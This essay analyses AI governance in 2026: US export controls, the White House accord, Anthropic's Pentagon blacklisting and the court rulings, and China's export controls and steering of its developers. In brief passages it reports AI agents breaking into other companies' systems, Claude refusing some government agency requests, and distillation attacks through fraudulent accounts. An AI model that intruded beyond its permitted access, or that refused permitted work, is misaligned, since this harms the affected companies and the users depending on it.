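Controlling any use of Fable 5 is legally difficult because a foreigner who types a question into it receives only text. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software on someone else's server is not an export if the software does not move. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and they are still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill suggests that its supporters were not confident Commerce already had this power. Legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, so the bill isn't conclusive, but together with the department's own opinions it makes the government's position look weak.

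Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion, which had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Judges usually dismiss a case when nothing remains for them to order, so lifting the directive may have spared the government a ruling. The government had avoided possible defeats in the *Progressive* and Bernstein cases in much the same way.

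The directive also raises the First Amendment question that Bernstein's case left open. Anthropic could have objected to unchecked discretion and the lack of prompt court review, as the appeals panel did about encryption licences. But Bernstein wanted to publish a program he had written himself, whereas Anthropic was selling a service, and it is unclear whether a model's answers count as anyone's speech. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights and explain how they work would be much closer to Bernstein's position. Courts might therefore give the most protection to the publication of weights, which a government cannot reverse.

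### GPT-5.6 and the summer's approvals

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. At the administration's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of trusted partners, AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported. OpenAI told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" for customers, while the company described it as a short-term step towards a wider release. The administration approved a full launch on 8 July.

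The government asked OpenAI to wait but did not order it to. The request carried weight because the government had forced a competitor to switch off its best models two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had good reason to think it could be next.

In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun deciding which companies got early access to new models. Anthropic had previously made these choices through Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official told it that the government does not approve releases. This denial is hard to reconcile with what happened to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, although officials may distinguish between approving a release and objecting to one.

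The same week, the government opened the clearinghouse that the executive order had called for, where officials and companies work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order required officials to set out the details of the voluntary arrangement in a framework by early August. Days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that nobody outside the process knew how a review would work, which models it would cover or whether developers could refuse in practice.

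The administration reportedly finished the framework on time but did not publish it, and several senators wrote to ask what it contained. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described a place in the trusted partner programme as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, and outsiders were confused about how the programme worked. Early access is valuable because it lets a bank search its own software with the newest model and perhaps find a flaw months before a criminal does, while banks left off the list have to wait.

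The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it, including whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch. If the framework keeps such institutes out, fewer people will be looking for security problems.

There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign intelligence services could learn what the NSA can detect. Secrecy about the procedure is much harder to justify, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review may take, who can apply to be a trusted partner, or how a developer can challenge a decision.

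### The White House accord

The companies themselves began asking for a slower pace in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman agreed within hours. Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents, programs that act on their own for long periods, had broken into other companies' computer systems.

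On 29 September the president answered with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On its single page, the accord asks each company to set up four layers of control:

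1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the whole arrangement.

The accord covers more dangers than the executive order, but it gives the government no role in any of the four layers. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord leaves room for later laws or regulations. Amodei called it only a start, while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

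The administration followed up on 3 December, when officials met the six companies and agreed on dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process to keep its models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards and aim to have had a board committee review its compliance. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised. But each company picks its own auditor and writes its own standards, and the accord sets no penalty for missing a date.

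### The companies ask for binding rules

By the autumn the companies were also holding models back voluntarily. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November but delayed the general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. A government that controls only releases has little control over such models, because a company can still use them internally, including to build their successors.

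On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would reach further back into development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he named five principles, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises as follows:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
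- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one.
- A company would have to meet set safety standards before making its models more capable.

The waiting period is a response to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei fears that models might soon be able to do this faster than people can check the results. He still opposes a full pause because he thinks it would let authoritarian states get ahead. Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

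VandeHei and Allen overstate most of the day's statements when they describe the leading companies as begging the government to stop them. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for shared limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement on human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was no way forward without regulation. Of these statements, only Amodei's asked for a law that would let the government block training or releases.

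In July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and an American-led body to oversee it, but already disagreed about how much power Washington should have.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks accused Amodei of attempting *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, especially when each has only one family of models, but that the many firms that build small custom models cannot. A $5 million audit, for example, would hardly affect Anthropic but could put a start-up that has raised $10 million out of business.

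Applying the rules only to the most capable models would miss some of the danger. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. But a law that also covered those models would impose the burdens Sacks describes.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic's own restraint has hurt it much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw its original training schedule, so nobody can confirm the delay. Anthropic told investors in October, in its share listing documents, that it was delaying the training of a new model by more than a month. In November it presented the delay to the public as an example of responsible behaviour. It still released its commercial products, and it alone decides which research counts as safety work exempt from the 14-day wait. This is a good argument against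 relying on voluntary pauses, and also an argument for the binding rules that Amodei wants, since an outside evaluator could check the dates.

Some of Amodei's proposals would be odd choices for a company trying to protect itself. He wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield developers from lawsuits. A waiting period would mostly affect the few developers, including Anthropic, whose models can help to build better ones. In 1586, London's privileged printers got the government to limit how many people could print. Amodei has instead asked for conditions that every frontier developer would have to meet, without capping their number.

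The proposed law could also fail by becoming mere paperwork. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports the risk assessments but expects that any developer determined to get around them could. Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with a Californian law and kept a separate one for its real policy. Companies have also given evaluators less access than they promised, to protect trade secrets. Companies that help write the rules can easily keep them vague, even if they sincerely want regulation.

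The informal system may be more open to favouritism than a law would be, because a large company can send its chief executive to the White House to negotiate over a delayed model and a start-up usually cannot.

### Congress after the November elections

Several bills with very different aims were before Congress by the end of the year. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the legal basis for orders like the one of 12 June. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to set rules for frontier models and for the president's power to restrict them. The think tank wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, provided that the government discloses the decision, courts can review it and, possibly, Congress can overturn it. A bill from Senator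 Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI more capable than people.

The measures with the nearest deadline are three bills, supported by Amodei, that would tighten restrictions on chip exports. One would track Nvidia's AI chips after they leave the country. Legislators were negotiating over whether to add the bills to a defence bill that has to pass before the end of 2026. The three bills would make it harder for rivals abroad to build frontier models but would not affect what American companies release at home.

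Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the results, together with public worry about security and jobs, made Congress more likely to pass a safety law. But Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. The administration has already used its power to block models, and may care more about limits on that power than about the power itself. Trump might therefore sign a law that gives the president clear authority, but one that gives developers deadlines and a right of appeal would be harder to pass.

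### Whether this amounts to licensing

No American law requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model, and the executive order disclaims any such requirement. But for eighteen days in June, Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access to two models. OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6 until officials agreed to a full launch. By July, the government was using something very close to a licensing system for these two companies' models with strong hacking abilities.

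The Center for American Progress goes further and says the August framework completes that system. This may be right, but outsiders can't tell from the evidence so far. Both known delays were short, and the government has not publicly refused any model permanently. It is unclear whether Google, Meta or xAI have had to wait for approval in the same way. Conner wrote both the think tank's analysis and the October article on the framework, so they should count as one opinion. Still, after what happened in June, developers have little reason to risk refusing.

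The companies would have more legal protection under formal licensing. The 1954 atomic energy law required companies to get a licence, but it also gave them hearings and access to the courts. In 2026 the government denies that it licenses models, and so avoids the obligations that usually come with licensing. A developer can face the same delay as a licence applicant without any published standard, written reasons or appeal.

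### Who can now decide, and who can object

The White House gained the most authority, because it can now influence which companies see a new model first and when everyone else gets it. It gained this authority without owning any part of the developers, although some people have proposed that the public should hold shares in them. The Commerce Department showed that it could shut down a worldwide service by sending a letter. The department's legal position is doubtful, but a company that suddenly loses access to its customers cannot wait months for a court to rule.

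The NSA's director gained the power to decide which models the government reviews. This is a conflict of interest because the NSA also wants to use these models. The longer others lack access to a capable model, the more use the agency gets from software flaws that nobody else has found. Truman kept the atomic bomb in civilian custody, whereas the executive order only requires the director to consult other officials.

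Developers lost some control over when they released models and who could use them. Trusted partners gained a head start in protecting their systems. Foreign customers learned that the US government could cut them off without warning, which makes open-weight models from China more attractive. Congress lost influence by leaving the executive branch to act alone.

The formal checks on these powers are weak. Courts can hear cases like Legion LegalTech's, but the government can withdraw an order before they rule. Congress can hold hearings and demand the framework, but its members had to write letters to ask what was in it. The secrecy also makes abuse harder to spot. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that lets its own party use a new model before an election and withholds it from the opposing party.

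Publicity worked better in June. Anthropic published its objections on the night of the shutdown, and Altman said publicly who had asked for the delay to GPT-5.6. A long ban on a leading model could also have damaged confidence in the American AI industry, which gave officials a reason to settle quickly. But this pressure depends on a developer willing to complain and a model people already know about. If officials quietly ask for a change to an unreleased model and the company agrees, customers won't know that anything changed.

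## The Pentagon and Anthropic dispute who sets the terms of use

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the armed forces use Claude for every lawful purpose, four months before the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to the company's newest models. In the Pentagon dispute, the government wanted more access for itself and Anthropic wanted to limit what the state could do with Claude. The later export restriction was meant to reduce the number of people who had a model.

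American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks and attacks a target without a human decision.

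### Two conditions and a deadline

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's own AI platform. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. In January Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

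Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to make decisions about killing people. That objection could disappear as models improve, while its objection to mass surveillance would grow stronger. The company argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways existing law was not written to address.

The Pentagon said it did not want to do either. According to the radio station WFMD, its spokesman Sean Parnell called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the conditions would have restricted it little in practice. But someone would still have had to decide what counted as mass surveillance or human involvement, and neither side wanted to leave that to the other.

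On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department or any other agency. Hegseth said the government might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

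The government never carried out the second threat, so no court had to decide whether the Act allowed it. The government usually uses the Act to have its orders filled first. It is less clear that the Act can force a company to sell on terms the company offers to nobody, and an order to retrain a model would go even further. The two threats also contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was indispensable and the other that it was too dangerous to use.

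### What the government banned

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump and Hegseth each announced a ban in a social media post, and on 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two procurement laws. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, says no American company had publicly received such a designation before. The two bans and two designations differed a good deal in scope.

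| Measure | Who had to comply | What it forbade | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Every federal agency | Any use of Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out | Government lost in August |
| Hegseth's announcement | Every company that does business with the military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | Government lost in August |
| Designation under a 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic products in purchases for national security systems | Government lost in August |
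| Designation under a 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | The Pentagon and its contractors | Claude in Pentagon systems and in work on Pentagon contracts | Government won in September; rehearing request pending |

Under the surviving ban, a contractor can still use Claude for other customers, according to an April court order printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But the boundary is hard to apply. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives accounting software that runs on Claude and indirectly supports a Pentagon contract as an unclear case, and predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. The 2018 law could also lead to a wider ban across civilian agencies, but only after a review involving several of them.

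### The California ruling

In March, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

The government's written case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one working day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation.

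Anthropic replied that it cannot alter or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this and instead raised the concern that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Michael also emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if he suspected Anthropic of sabotage.

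Lin held that the 2010 law did not apply either. It concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she did not think a supplier became an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal.

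### The appeals ruling and the dissent

On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges under the 2018 law directly, upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "otherwise manipulate" requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulates its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", as the Associated Press reported in *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

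The majority pointed out that Claude had already refused tasks from government users. In 2025 it turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A dispute had also arisen over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. An Anthropic executive had raised questions about it, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The two incidents are reasonable grounds for worrying about reliability, but neither suggests sabotage.

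Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the neighbouring words, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant hostile or deceptive acts. On the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor whose terms the Pentagon dislikes must give in or risk being officially labelled a security threat. National Law Review adds that the ruling could reach any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. The law requires the defence secretary to find that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the majority let Hegseth choose a "clean break" over a slower review of each use of Claude. That leaves little to stop a secretary from using the law against an ordinary supplier.

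The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because the wording differs. They disagree more directly about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and still won government contracts, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Henderson did not decide the free speech question. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, which fits Katsas's account. The narrow exclusion therefore looks like a response to the refusal. But the wider bans look like punishment, because a wish for better contract terms doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not buy it.

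On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December.

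The Pentagon has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions go beyond the two conditions at issue in court, possibly because the failed talks left older terms in place.

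### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal covered classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted one. The deal also reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He had just lost the business to a competitor, so his description deserves some skepticism.

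If OpenAI's safety layer can block requests, it may restrain the Pentagon more in practice than Anthropic's contract terms did. The layer would also be a restriction built into a supplier's product, which the appeals majority treated as a form of manipulation. Whether OpenAI avoids the same label may therefore depend on staying on good terms with the Pentagon.

### Whether a supplier should have a veto

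The government's best argument is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can stop paying for a programme, but neither can dismiss Amodei. Commanders also need to know beforehand what their software will do. Michael told the California court that, according to Anthropic's leaders, the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

If armed boats were approaching an American warship too fast for officers to approve each shot, letting software choose the targets could be lawful, and many people would support it. Anthropic's condition would rule out using Claude for this, and nobody wants the captain to have to ask the company for permission during an attack. Anthropic could answer that Claude might fire on a fishing boat. That warning is serious, since the developer may know about failures that the navy's tests missed. But it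 is still a judgement about military risk, which the navy has more experience in making and has to answer for.

A right to refuse would also protect suppliers with less attractive principles. A company whose owner disliked one of America's allies could forbid the use of its model to defend that ally.

The argument for "all lawful uses" is weaker when the law is out of date. Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records for millions of phones and asks Claude to list everyone who attended protests against the president, along with their employers and friends. Many people would call this an abuse, but a supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses would have no grounds to object. Congress could ban the practice, which is the usual reply, but it would first have to find out about a secret programme and then pass a bill that the president who ordered it could veto. Human analysts might refuse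 to compile the list or leak the programme's existence, but software does neither unless someone has designed it to.

Anthropic's conditions would have been a weak defence even here, because they were promises in a contract and the company could not see what Pentagon users asked Claude or stop them from asking. The conditions might have deterred a cautious official or given a whistleblower a clear breach to report. Restrictions trained into the model would work better, but they are what worried the appeals court.

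Much of the conflict disappears if a supplier can refuse a sale but cannot interfere with a system already in use. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon replied that Claude could still reach it through subcontractors. This is a fair reason to exclude Claude from Pentagon work, but not to ban a contractor from using it for other work.

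That compromise depends on the government being able to buy from another supplier. If one company had an unmatched model, its refusal to sell would work as a veto. Limits written by Congress would then be much better than limits negotiated by a chief executive, because they would bind every supplier and outlast any one contract.

### Who had the stronger hand

Anthropic could refuse because the Pentagon was a small part of its business. The appeals court observed that the company's reported value had passed $900 billion after the exclusion, and it went public in November at a valuation well above that. Aerospace firms, which Leung found cannot survive without government contracts, would have found it much harder to refuse.

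The courts also protected Anthropic. Before Lin suspended the measures, more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worries, and it estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they all took effect. The legal site Lawfare argued in an early analysis that the government had no right to blacklist a company over contract terms but could frighten the company's investors and customers just by announcing a blacklisting. A smaller company might have given in before a judge could act.

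The Pentagon needed Anthropic more than its statements suggested. It used the company's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos within weeks of the designation. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, and Hegseth told Amodei that none of them had raised the same concerns. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, so the government may have gained more influence over those companies than over Anthropic.

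Anthropic kept its two conditions, but they apply only to its own models. The Pentagon can use a competitor's model for anything the law and that competitor allow. A company with a long lead over its rivals could restrain the government much more, but the government would also have more reason to override it. It might try to do so with the Defense Production Act, which it threatened to use against Anthropic but did not.

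## China's control of its AI firms, and the limits it sets on restriction elsewhere

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies, like their American rivals, but it is hard to imagine one of them suing its government, as Anthropic did. Chinese officials can usually direct a company without owning it, through the many permits, reviews and favours they can give or withhold. The Cairo Review calls this *state steering*. This control matters outside China because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, which limits what the US government can achieve by restricting American ones.

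### How Beijing steers private developers

Chinese companies must register the algorithms behind many online services with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In December 2025 the regulator proposed extending this requirement to chatbots that imitate a human personality. It would review the filings every year and require a security assessment of any such chatbot with more than a million registered users, according to CoinGeek's *China moves to rein in 'anthropomorphic' AI chatbots*. The draft would also ban content that harms "national honor and interests", so it covers politics as well as safety.

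The regulator can also investigate how a company handles data. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best-known developers, had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. The requests included police records and footage from cameras near military sites in Chengdu, so sensitive Chinese data had apparently gone to an American company. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* reports that the regulator summoned all seven Chinese companies in Anthropic's report, then concentrated on these two, sending officials to their offices to question executives and staff.

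State investment gives Beijing influence over compute. The agency that oversees centrally owned companies has pushed them to build more computing capacity and to work with AI developers, who may come to depend on that capacity. Officials also influence which chips private firms buy. President Trump said Beijing had broadly refused to let firms buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own", according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. His explanation fits China's long effort to replace foreign chips, though he is not a neutral source on Chinese policy.

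The Communist Party has its own channels into companies, though outsiders rarely see it use them. The Cairo Review lists these channels among Beijing's tools but gives no case in which they changed a developer's decision.

China's limits on AI firms' staff are easier to document. Some founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, regardless of rank. Since 15 September, citizens who break technology export rules can also be banned from leaving China, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports.

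Beijing can also stop the sale of a company. In December 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $2 billion for Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities made Meta undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China while they investigated.

### Would seizing a developer backfire?

The Cairo Review argues that a state takeover of an AI firm would drive away researchers and weaken the pressure on it from customers and from rivals in several cities. Chinese officials seem to recognise these risks. A 2025 law promises support for private business, and planning documents call for better pay and easier movement between companies and research institutes. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to try tighter licences, compulsory access and control over compute first, and to take ownership only if a firm became both indispensable and unmanageable.

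Beijing's recent conduct suggests it worries less about losing talent than this argument implies. The travel limits make it harder for Chinese firms to recruit, and may push ambitious engineers to move abroad before they become important enough to restrict. When Beijing undid the Manus sale, other founders learned that they might never be able to sell to a foreign buyer. Officials accepted both drawbacks. The travel limits also make seizure less risky, because the researchers they cover cannot take their skills to California.

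Researchers can still leave the company, or stay and do no more than they are told. The drafting of the government's new export controls also suggests that it still wants the firms' cooperation. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) relays a state-media account that officials consulted leading companies beforehand and that the final draft reflected several of their requests. It is difficult to tell whether Beijing holds back because it fears losing researchers or because it already gets what it wants. The second reason would no longer apply if a major developer refused an order during a crisis over Taiwan.

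### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and the other 17 would need a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the details. The bans cover software that writes and disguises malicious code for attacks on critical systems, AI agents for defence or core government systems, and models trained on the state's most sensitive data. The licensed technologies include tools for finding software flaws, some chip designs, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips. A licence would also be necessary to export the weights, source code or design of a large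 model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures, such as performance or use.

No known Chinese training run currently meets the first test. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, as of 20 October, the largest known runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. But four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters. The third test does not specify whose rankings count, so officials could apply it to almost any leading Chinese model.

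What the company must do depends on how the model reaches foreigners. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the commerce ministry's explanation, which would treat a model in the licensed category like this:

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or requests to the developer's servers | No licence |
| From a copy on the Chinese company's own servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
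| From a copy on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | Licence, which can be automatic |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No licence |

The exemption for published work therefore covers papers and weights that are already public, but it does not leave a developer free to publish the next model. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, points out that China has never used automatic licences for technology exports, so nobody knows how automatic they will be. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days.

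The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they sell any of the 40 technologies to a foreigner, license it for use abroad, or let a foreigner take control of the company that owns it. The rule also covers deals that were already under way. The ministry learns from registration who is sending what to whom, but companies do not need its permission. The controls themselves were still a draft on 1 December, when the law firm Yulchon described them in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026).

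So far the new rule has not stopped open releases. According to the state-media account, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then published their work as planned, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that Beijing wants the ability to cut off technology later. This explains why the rules don't cover apps, since foreigners who use an app still depend on its Chinese provider, unlike those who download the weights. China has used export licences this way before. Colville notes that slow licensing of rare earths, metals that many industries need, crippled supplies abroad in 2025. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, which is plausible for hacking tools but doesn't explain a rule triggered by a model's popularity. Foreign companies that adopted Chinese models after Washington's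 shutdown of Fable 5 in June can keep the copies they have, but Beijing could now delay the next version.

### Open weights and the size of the gap

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) stresses that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. An American restriction on a closed model therefore loses much of its value once someone abroad publishes an equally capable open one.

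How soon that happens is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months, but does not explain Mozilla's method. The usual approach is to count the months between a closed model first reaching a certain score on a set of tests and an open model matching it. This can understate the gap if developers train their models to do well on those tests. It also leaves out the time a company has a model before releasing it. If a company finishes a model in January, releases it in April and sees an open model match it in August, the published gap is four months, but the company's lead was seven.

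Comparing computing power suggests a longer gap. Colville puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 10²⁶ training operations, five times the largest known Chinese figure. If the biggest training runs grew fourfold each year, closing that gap would take about fourteen months. But a model's capability depends on more than computing power. Chinese developers often save computing power with designs that activate only a small part of the model for each task, and they can train their models on the answers of American ones.

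### Training on a rival's answers

In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The developer does not need the strong model's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but American developers forbid competitors to do it with theirs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July.

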